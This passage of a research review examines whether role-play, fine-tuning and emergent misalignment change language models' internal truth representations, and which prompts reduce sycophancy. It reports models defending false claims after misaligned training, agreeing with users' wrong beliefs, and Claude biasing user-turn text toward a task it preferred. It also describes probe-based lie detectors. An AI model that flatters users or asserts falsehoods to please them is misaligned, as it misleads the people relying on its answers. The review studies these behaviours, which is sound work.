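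The 56% defence rate is weaker evidence of a changed belief than it seems, because the misaligned models' behaviour didn't closely follow the probe's truth scores. They defended false claims at high rates in every category, including claims about ordinary facts, where the scores had hardly changed. A general tendency to defend any statement doesn't fully explain this, since Llama defended true statements only 35% of the time.

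### The protection gap

The same paper reports much larger numbers for what it calls the protection gap, which seem to conflict with the +0.05:

gap = (change in score for false claims the character believed) − (change in score for false claims the character rejected)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.93 for fine-tuning, +0.86 for system prompts, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for biographical facts. These are differences in the probe's raw score, not on the calibrated scale, where +0.93 would mean that the character's errors scored almost as true as real facts. The raw gap can be large even if the score for the character's beliefs never rises. The changes at layer 30 show how this happens.

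| Statements | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False, and the character believed them | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the character rejected them | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, and the character accepted them | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

Every score fell. With fine-tuning, scores at this layer fell by 0.07 for the claims the character believes and by 1.67 for the claims it rejects, a gap of +1.60. The character's beliefs therefore declined less than the rejected claims, but they didn't move towards truth.

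That decline probably isn't a change of belief either. If it were, playing Darwin would have made Llama doubt simple facts more than anything else. The probes were trained on plain text, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that they do no better than chance on chat-format statements at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but much better at layer 56. At layer 56, the researchers also retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and calibrated its scores. The gap for ordinary fine-tuning then disappeared (−0.029), while the gap for character training was +0.201.

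Much of the gap also doesn't depend on the particular character. At layer 30, the gap was +0.88 with 32 facts from the right biography, +0.67 with facts from other characters' biographies, and +0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts. Reading about almost any historical person seems to make old beliefs fit the context better.

Character training made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The retrained probe also gave lower scores to truths that people in the character's era would have rejected. Ordinary fine-tuning and prompting didn't lower these scores.

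### Conversations that reverse the reading

A role can have a much larger effect when the model spends several turns arguing for a view. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", added each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A probe then scored both answers. The measure, called the margin, adds up the difference between the two scores over all questions:

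margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

A negative margin means that the probe gives the false answers higher scores.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science. A probe that had seemed to detect facts may therefore have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. To correct for this, they trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so it had to identify the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

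They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. On questions related to that conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% and the improved probe's margin became negative. On general factual questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% and the margin stayed roughly the same. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, although the "factual" answers to those questions are more debatable.

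Several further tests suggest that role-play is the cause. When two models in a script argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, even though the model had supposedly written it. After the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change with the role the model is playing and do not reflect a lasting change in its knowledge.

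If the probe measures what the model represents as true, then a role can temporarily change those representations, not just the model's voice, without any training.

### Single claims and long dialogues

One possible explanation is that Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read an answer in the model's own turn. A model might represent a false claim as true only when it makes the claim itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they moved the claims to the model's turn, but they still tested prewritten statements rather than answers the model had produced.

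von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used the model's own answers. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half as a default assistant and half as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently said, provided the assistant was right.

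Every false answer in this test follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also put both the true and false answers after the character prompt. A new probe still separated them, scoring 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.900 in all three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

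| | Sturgeon and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
| What precedes the claim | A character prompt, biographical facts or training | A character prompt and one question | Several turns of conversation in a role |
| Where the probe reads | The last token of a claim in the user's turn | The end of the model's turn, for the new probe | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
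| Main result | Little change after prompting or ordinary fine-tuning | True and false answers stay separable | The reading reverses on topics the conversation covered |

The second and third columns both include Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Opposite-day training can't fully explain it either, because the new probe was also trained on examples in which the model was told to give wrong answers. The remaining differences include the length and content of the conversation and the token the probe reads.

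The content of the dialogues seems the most likely explanation. In the long dialogues, the model repeatedly argues for the view that the questions later test, while its representation of unrelated facts stays intact. Neither a prompt that names Darwin nor a set of 32 facts about his life contains an argument for the aether. Running the new probe on the chakra conversation would be a good test. If it still separated true from false, the reversal would be specific to the direction that Lampinen and colleagues measured. If it failed too, the default answer might become harder to recover. Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work.

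### What truth probes may be tracking

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples. If true statements are also the ones the model is most likely to write, a probe may learn likelihood instead of truth. The opposite-day result shows how easily this can happen. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for it directly, using examples in which truth conflicted with another property.

In the compliance test, a user asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Eight of the nine earlier probes in the main results for Llama scored below chance, from 0.03 to 0.39. The ninth scored 0.96, but it tended to rank answers backwards on other tests. So these probes had learned something closer to whether an answer follows the instructions than whether it is true.

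Other tests made the false answer more likely, or gave the model a character who privately held a false belief. The new probe scored perfectly on all three tests, which is partly expected because the researchers designed its training data to rule out such shortcuts. Its result with the anti-factual characters is better evidence, since none of those characters appeared in its training data.

The work on historical characters relies on a probe similar to one that von Klinski and colleagues trained on plain factual statements. Their probe scored only 0.63 on the Llama role-play answers and 0.61 when both answers followed the character prompt. The two studies used different training statements, so the results don't transfer exactly. But a small change in such a probe's score could mean either that role-play changes little or that the probe is bad at detecting the change.

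Two findings support Sturgeon and colleagues' probes. At layer 56 of Llama, they ranked true statements above false ones in chat format with a score of 0.92. The probe's score for a claim also helped predict whether the fine-tuned model would defend it. The model defended claims scoring one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. This relationship is weak, but it would be hard to explain if the probe measured nothing relevant.

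Context can change a truth probe's output even without role-play. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that this often happened with sentences that shouldn't affect whether a claim is true. They also found that moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction influenced the conclusion's position along that direction. The model therefore seems to use these directions when it reasons from the text it has been given. Such a direction could measure what follows from the conversation so far rather than what is true in the world.

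### Two pictures of role-play

It is also unclear whose belief a truth probe should detect. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a model has no beliefs of its own and compares it to an improvising performer who keeps many possible characters in play and narrows them down as the conversation continues. In a game of twenty questions, the model doesn't need to choose an object at the start. If asked several times to reveal the object, it may name different ones that all fit its earlier answers.

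On this view, the model is a simulator and its characters are simulations. A character can believe in the aether in roughly the sense that a character in a novel can, but the model has no truer voice of its own behind the characters. Suppose a model's training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as playing an honest, knowledgeable person from 2018. A probe that still separates true from false while the model plays Darwin may therefore have found knowledge that is useful for simulating many different characters, but it has not found what the model secretly believes.

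Their argument is mainly about base models, and they warn that later training may blur the line between simulator and character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to trained assistants, treating the Assistant as one more simulated character, which later training selects and refines. On this account, the default assistant's view that von Klinski and colleagues measure belongs to one particular character, though it is the character whose answers users normally want.

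According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who gives bad medical advice is more likely to be malicious, so training on such advice makes the model simulate a more malicious Assistant in all contexts. The same behaviour is different evidence when the prompt asks for it. Models trained on insecure code don't become broadly misaligned if the user explicitly requests it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

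This could explain why fine-tuning on Darwin's answers changed so little. Because the prompt named Darwin, the examples were evidence about Darwin and had little effect on the Assistant. The bad medical advice had no such explanation in the prompt, so it was evidence about the Assistant. A direct test would be to train a model on bad medical advice that the prompt had requested, then check whether its truth scores for atrocity claims still rose.

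Sturgeon and colleagues suggest instead that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. One of their reasons is that emergent misalignment rotated Llama's truth direction, leaving a cosine of 0.58 with the original at layer 56. But character training rotated it further, to 0.40, and ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.82, so rotation doesn't track the size of the change in belief very well. Marks and colleagues point to evidence for selection in GPT-4o, where a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

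The two explanations may be hard to tell apart from answers alone. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate Alice, who knows and lies, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and both would give the same answer. A probe that tracked the active character's beliefs would flag Alice's answer as a lie but not Bob's, while a probe for the default Assistant's knowledge might flag both.

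It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. One finding suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a task Claude liked and one it disliked. It gave the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. If the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes as the user, other roles may also affect each other's text.

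### Whether changing the role back is enough

If a prompt set the role, changing it back will probably restore the usual answers. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation removes the role completely. Within the same conversation, recovery may be incomplete, as it was after the model criticised its claims about chakras. Pushing the model back along the Assistant Axis might help, but nobody has shown that this also restores its representation of the facts under discussion.

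In a long conversation, steering can also do the opposite of what was intended. Lampinen and colleagues built a vector from general factual questions that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". It worked on questions about chakras in a new conversation, but after a conversation about chakras it made the model more likely to answer "No". The effect didn't reverse in a conversation about consciousness. A vector tested only on short prompts could therefore make a model worse in conversations where it has drifted.

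Training can make a model keep making a false claim when its perspective changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Some models received a claim in a persuasive system prompt, while others were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where it was true. Both groups used the claim in related tasks, but the prompted models often abandoned it when challenged.

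The researchers then told the models to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught," which is close to asking for a change of frame. The prompted models then used the false facts much less, but the trained models used them only slightly less. The trained models also represented most of the false claims much as they represented genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

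The same problem would limit an intervention like the reality router from the cup stories. The router only selects the model's answer about reality and can't correct it. If training had made the model represent Sydney as Australia's capital, a perfect switch from the user's belief to reality would still produce "Sydney". A method that acts during training, such as preventative steering, might be more likely to prevent the change, but it would need testing with truth probes as well as trait scores.

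Emergent misalignment may be easier to reverse than its effect on truth probes suggests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that became misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8–24.2%, depending on the steering method. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%.

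The paper concludes that the training did not rotate the honesty direction, but the steering result alone doesn't show this. A vector can still work after a rotation if enough of it points the right way, and a cosine of 0.58 might be enough. Honesty and truth may also have different directions. The practical result is more important. An old vector restored honesty, but about a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

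*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether emergent misalignment is a stable change. At first, a few aligned examples seemed enough to remove it. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Internal changes during training didn't reliably match changes in behaviour, and the paper suggests that the effect may come partly from surface features of the data. These experiments are a reason not to treat every shift after fine-tuning as a new worldview.

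The most useful experiment on character training, which has not yet been done, would remove the character's system prompt and ask the trained model to answer as its usual Assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their trained models with the prompt in place, so they measured the combined effect of the training and the prompt. Testing without it would show how much of the change remained. If the truth scores returned to normal and the model gave modern answers again, even this deeper training would mostly have taught it a role it can stop playing.

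## Changing the perspective by wording the prompt

Users can change how they phrase a message, and companies can add instructions to a system prompt. Neither needs access to a model's internals, so prompts work on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't change. Prompting is the baseline for judging internal methods, and it is sometimes hard to beat. In Bohacek and colleagues' test, the best of ten steered versions only tied with the better of two prompts.

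Another way to try to change the perspective is to reword the prompt. If a model answers "Sydney" because it has confused the user's belief with the facts, wording that separates the two should help.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about seven billion parameters each on four-option MMLU questions. Before each question, the user endorsed a random wrong option, as in "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

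The researchers then added the user's level of expertise and reworded the same belief in the third person. "As an expert in abstract algebra, I believe" became a statement about an expert and what "they believe". The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer endorsed in the prompt.

| Model | "I believe", beginner | "I believe", expert | "They believe", beginner | "They believe", expert |
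|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

First-person wording produced more agreement in every model. Wang and colleagues report an average difference of 13.6%, but the difference averages about 16 points in their detailed results, which include an intermediate level of expertise.

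They also conclude that models ignore expertise because the models don't represent it. That fits the first-person results, but not the third-person ones. When the believer was someone other than the user, all four instruction-tuned models followed an expert more often than a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. These models seem to take some account of expertise, but to defer to beginner users about as much as to expert users.

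Models still made the error when the prompt stated the belief in the third person. Every model chose an expert's wrong answer more than 25% of the time, the rate expected from a model that ignored the opinion and guessed. A slip specific to the user's belief can't explain the remaining errors.

Less agreement also didn't always mean more correct answers. With experts, the change to the third person lowered OPT's agreement by 22 points but raised its accuracy by only 7, because the model often picked a different wrong answer. The researchers also counted agreement on questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so the agreement rates are not strictly rates of factual sycophancy.

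Changing "I believe" to "they believe" changes the believer as well as the pronoun. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, kept the believer the same and compared "I believe" with "the user believes". The odds of a higher sycophancy score were only about 1.25 times as high with "I". The studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that whose belief it is matters more than the grammatical person. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that newer commercial models follow an unsupported claim more often when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party.

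Who holds the belief may matter less than which answer the prompt contains. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied the user's stance and the stated answer separately, and found that for short factual answers, the stated answer accounts for almost all of the effect. If so, the word "Sydney" causes most of the problem, whoever says it, and changing the attribution can have only a limited effect.

### The late-layer difference

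To see where the first-person effect arises, Wang and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B with a method called the logit lens. It treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final one, which gives the probabilities the model would assign to the next token if it stopped there. They compared the probabilities after a plain question with those after a question that came with an opinion, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

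D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of token x after the plain question, and Q(x) is its probability after the question with the opinion. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The divergence stayed near zero until about layer 24 of 32 for both wordings. It then rose faster with "I believe" than with "they believe", and reached a higher peak in the final layer. Wang and colleagues infer that a first-person opinion overrides the model's knowledge more strongly than a third-person one.

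However, the final layer's probabilities determine the model's answer, so a wording that changes more answers will normally produce a larger divergence there. To that extent, the late rise only repeats the behavioural result. The average activations for the two wordings were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04 for experts. But the prompts in each group share words that the other group lacks, so some separation would appear even if that separation had no effect on the answer.

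The same paper includes an interchange intervention, but it doesn't settle the question. Copying Llama's layer 32 activations from a run without an opinion in the prompt into a run with one reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. Layer 32 is the model's last layer, where the answer is nearly determined, so the copying may just transfer that answer. The paired runs also differed in whether the prompt contained an opinion, not in whose opinion it was.

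A better experiment would copy earlier activations between first-person and third-person runs in which the stated beliefs are different wrong answers. Suppose the user believes the answer is B in one run, and a professor believes it is C in the other. If copying a few directions from the professor's run changed the model's answer from B to the correct one, rather than to C, those directions would carry something about who holds the belief but not which answer they believe. Steele and colleagues used this logic to separate colours from frames.

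### Turning an assertion into a question

Changing the pronoun was a minor part of Dubois and colleagues' study. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten assertions that varied in certainty and pronoun, half supporting the claim in the question and half opposing it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each version, and two language models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for faults such as flattery and excessive agreement.

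Questions scored close to zero. Assertions had about 34 times the odds of a higher score. Among assertions, plain statements scored lowest, beliefs scored higher and convictions scored highest. The effect of certainty may differ between models, though. In *SWAY* (2026), raising the user's commitment from low to medium in one kind of statement shifted Claude Haiku and Gemma in opposite directions.

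The gap between questions and assertions is partly a result of the measure itself. A reply can't give in to a view the user hasn't expressed, so a judge will find little to penalise after a bare question. The tests of remedies are more informative because every message in them began as an assertion. The table converts the paper's coefficients into odds. A figure of 0.5 means the remedy halved the odds of scoring above any given level.

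| Remedy | Messages tested | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Change "I" to "the user" before answering | First-person assertions | 0.79 |
| Instruction to answer without being sycophantic | First-person assertions | 0.50 |
| Instruction to answer without being sycophantic | All assertions | 0.54 |
| Rewrite the assertion as a question, then answer it | All assertions | 0.38 |
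| Have another model rewrite it, and answer only the question | All assertions | 0.19 |

The last remedy rewrites the user's assertion as a question and gives the answering model only the question. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" This comes close to showing what the model would say without the user's view. When one model did both the rewriting and the answering, the user's assertion was still in the conversation, and the benefit was smaller.

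So the most effective remedy is to delete the user's belief from the prompt. That is reasonable when the user wants to know about the world, but it would be a poor general rule. If a user writes "I think the capital is Sydney" and later asks for a summary of their own views, a model that received only "Is Sydney the capital?" can't provide one.

The experiment also cannot show whether users who are right still get agreement, because the topics have no agreed answers. Dubois and colleagues call for a test of whether replies stay factual. Their results also may not carry over to the Sydney example, which already contains a question, because the messages they rewrote contained only an assertion.

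A simpler approach is to tell the model to set the user's view aside. The baseline instruction in SWAY includes "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." But Shapira and colleagues found that prompts against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

### Answering as Andrew

Another kind of prompt has the model answer as someone else. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) borrowed this idea from research on distanced self-talk, in which people reason about themselves in the third person. They begin the prompt with "You are Andrew. Andrew is an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning." They then ask for Andrew's opinion, which the model gives in the first person.

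They tested it in five-turn conversations. In the debate test, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In the false-presupposition test, the user asked a question based on a false assumption, then pressed the model to accept that assumption in later turns. The score is the average number of turns before the model gave in, so higher is better. "You" refers to a prompt with the same description as Andrew's but no name.

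| Model | Debate: ordinary / You / Andrew | False presupposition: ordinary / You / Andrew |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 / 1.10 / 4.02 | 1.93 / 1.83 / 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 / 2.81 / 4.56 | 1.45 / 1.59 / 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 / 2.36 / 3.87 | 1.86 / 2.00 / 1.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 / 3.91 / 4.83 | 3.21 / 3.30 / 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 / 4.90 / 4.83 | 2.92 / 3.25 / 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 / 4.59 / 4.74 | 2.92 / 3.08 / 3.43 |

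Hong and colleagues report that the third-person prompt reduced sycophancy in debate by up to 63.8%. That figure appears to be Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 3.19 turns divided by the maximum of five. The comparison with the "You" prompt shows that the gain didn't come from describing the model as honest and independent. The strongest models gained little or nothing, mostly because they already kept their position for nearly all five turns.

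The prompt had no consistent effect on how models handled false presuppositions, which are much closer to the Sydney error. The differences between the four special prompts were not statistically significant in any model. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures. When asked directly about presuppositions they had failed to challenge, the models correctly called 51% to 75% of them false.

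The debate prompt may explain the difference between the two tests. It contains Andrew's position, followed by a question about what Andrew thinks, so the model can succeed by reporting a belief already in the text. This does change the frame, but to Andrew's belief rather than to reality. The false-presupposition prompt doesn't include a position for Andrew, so the model still has to recall the fact and contradict the user.

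The debate score also rewards stubbornness. The user never offers a good argument, so a model that would ignore even good arguments gets full marks. That is acceptable for testing whether a model can hold an assigned position, but it reveals little about whether the model would change its mind when it should.

### Agreeable characters

Andrew is a single character with a flattering description. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) compared 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, in 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness on a 40-item personality questionnaire, then played each character in reply to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and sought agreement.

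More agreeable characters agreed with users more often in nine of the 13 models. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, so it could not show a relationship.

The correlation of 0.87 measures how closely agreeableness and sycophancy moved together, not how much sycophancy changed. In Llama, the characters' average sycophancy rate was 5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so a character one standard deviation more agreeable than average would be only about 7 points more sycophantic. The default assistant's rate was 36%, so playing almost any character made a larger difference than the character's personality did. In all nine models with the positive correlation, the average character was less sycophantic than the default assistant.

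Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model a perspective to maintain. But they detected agreement by matching keywords and patterns, which might miss agreement from a character who speaks in an unusual way. Some of the correlation is also unsurprising, because a model told to play an accommodating person should accommodate people. The prompts asked about opinions, so the model could agree without making a factual error.

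These results are the prompting counterpart to the experiments by Kelkar and colleagues, who used role vectors to steer towards characters such as Skeptic. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show whether a role vector works better than asking the model to be a skeptic. That comparison would be easy to run, and role vectors are of little practical use if prompting works better.

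### Two weeks of conversation

Users also reveal their views without stating them in the current message. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries, about 90 each over two weeks. They then gave these histories to several models and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

A response counted as agreement sycophancy if it failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The test used ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had blamed the writer. The table shows the rate of agreement sycophancy without any conversation history, and how it changed after adding either the full conversations or a short profile distilled from them.

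| Model | No history | Full conversations | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the user. Long conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini, so information about the user's beliefs can't explain all of the increase.

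Perspective sycophancy is closer to a frame error. The models explained one possible policy on each of ten political topics, and participants rated from 1 to 4 how well each explanation reflected their own views. The prompt was about policy and didn't mention the participant's opinion. Conversation history alone made no significant difference, but where a model could accurately infer a participant's politics, its explanations moved towards those views by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points.

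This is what we would expect if the user's view leaks into answers about the world, because a model can't mirror a view it hasn't inferred. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the researchers didn't control which participants revealed their politics, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how they rated the explanations. It also isn't clear that the mirroring was a mistake, since the model had to choose one policy from many and might reasonably choose one that interested the user.

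### Correcting a belief instead of reporting it

All these prompts are meant to stop the user's belief from affecting answers about the world. KaBLE tests for the opposite error, in which the model corrects the user's belief instead of reporting it. In the journal version, Suzgun and colleagues report that when the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

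This error is also worse in the first person. On Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard for the benchmark, models average 80.7% on tasks about a third person's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own. So models seem to follow a belief introduced by "I believe" too readily when asked about the facts, and to report it less reliably when asked what the user believes.

One explanation is that models are worse at separating a user's belief from reality than at separating Mary's. Another is that assistants have learned both to please users and to correct them, and the form of the question determines which they do. The two errors appeared in different tests and mostly in different models, so the pattern could also result from those differences.

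A fix for sycophancy that makes the KaBLE error worse hasn't selected the right frame. An instruction to disregard the user's premise could easily do this, because the model needs that premise to answer a question about the user's belief. Changing "I" to "the user" barely reduced sycophancy in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, but it might help with KaBLE, because models are better at reporting beliefs in the third person. None of the studies here that tested prompts against sycophancy tried them on questions about what the user believes. Doing so would take little more than asking, after the same assertion, both whether it is true and whether the user believes it, with and without the prompt.

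Even if a prompt passed both tests, the results would not show how it works. Suppose a user adds "Answer from the facts, whatever I believe", and the model changes its answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra". The instruction may have selected the reality frame, or it may have made the model discount everything the user said. The added words may also have affected the answer in some unrelated way. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to intervene on the model's activations while the prompt is in use. If the prompt works by selecting the reality frame, removing a router like the one in the cup stories should cancel the prompt's benefit.

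## Whether sycophancy comes from taking the user's view or from trusting the user's claim

A reality router can't help a model that already answers about the world but gives the user's claim too much weight. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy mostly comes from this excess trust. Other researchers find that models retain the right answer internally but still agree with the user, which looks more like answering from the wrong perspective or a trained habit of compliance.

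### Claims from experts, textbooks and tools

Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and put them to four commercial models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they used the one that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible. The endorsement came from the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the tested model had called.

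Models changed some answers in response to every kind of source, but they changed far more for credible sources than for the user. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. Models also followed an anonymous source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, as the excess-trust account predicts.

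Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much such a claim should count. If a source is right with probability r on questions with n options, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, then

new odds = old odds × r / ((1 − r)/(n − 1))

where the odds compare the source's answer with any one alternative. With four options, a source that is 90% accurate multiplies the odds by 27, and one that is 50% accurate multiplies them by 3. A source that is 20% accurate does worse than guessing and multiplies them by 0.75. If a model starts at 99 to 1 for Canberra over Sydney, it should still favour Canberra by nearly 4 to 1 after a 90% accurate source says "Sydney". So a model that gives up a well-known fact because a professor disagrees may also be too trusting. Shapira and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an ideal, since real conversations rarely supply the numbers.

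Models were especially likely to follow an answer that came directly from the lookup tool, but most shifted their answers nearly as much when the user reported that the tool had returned it. The apparent basis of a claim therefore matters more than whether the tool or the user delivers it, so a user can make a model more likely to accept a claim by attributing it to a tool.

These results are good evidence that models treat outside claims as evidence, but it is less clear whether they treat the user's own claims that way. Wang and colleagues found that smaller models deferred about as much to self-described beginners as to experts, which would be odd if the models were weighing evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave track records only to "an independent source", never to the user, so their accuracy results can't settle the question.

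When a user's wrong claim makes a model uncertain, that is further evidence against a simple frame error. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three Chinese models on 12,165 questions based on real searches, which they could answer with yes, no or uncertain. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's wrong one, and 18.4% to "uncertain". A model that had read the user's belief by mistake should give the user's answer. The shift to "uncertain" makes more sense if the model treated the claim as evidence against what it knew, although it may also have been hedging to avoid contradicting the user.

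### When the user can't see the answer

If agreement serves to gain the user's approval, it should decrease when the user will never see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

The models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers added a second decision to the same prompts. A model could choose RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, or SAFE, which earned a fixed number regardless. The best choice depended on the audience in only some versions. Together, this decision and direct questions about who would see the answer tested whether the models understood the condition and could act on it.

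The result is evidence against a calculated bid for approval, but much weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, which could persist even when the user can't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on factual correctness. That instruction may have removed much of the incentive to please the user even when the user was watching, so making the answers private would have had little further effect.

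### Models that resist users also resist corrections

A model's resistance to users would be less valuable if the model also resisted everyone else. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by adding questions that a model had first answered wrongly and having the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. These made up half of the questions in the comparison below.

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
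|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These rates include warranted agreement as well as sycophancy, because the model should have accepted the suggestion on half of the questions. If both halves count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible source's corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the source's false claims. Opus 5 also distinguished less between the two speakers. Its odds of adopting an answer were about 1.4 times as high when the source suggested it as when the user did, compared with about 14 times for Sonnet 5.

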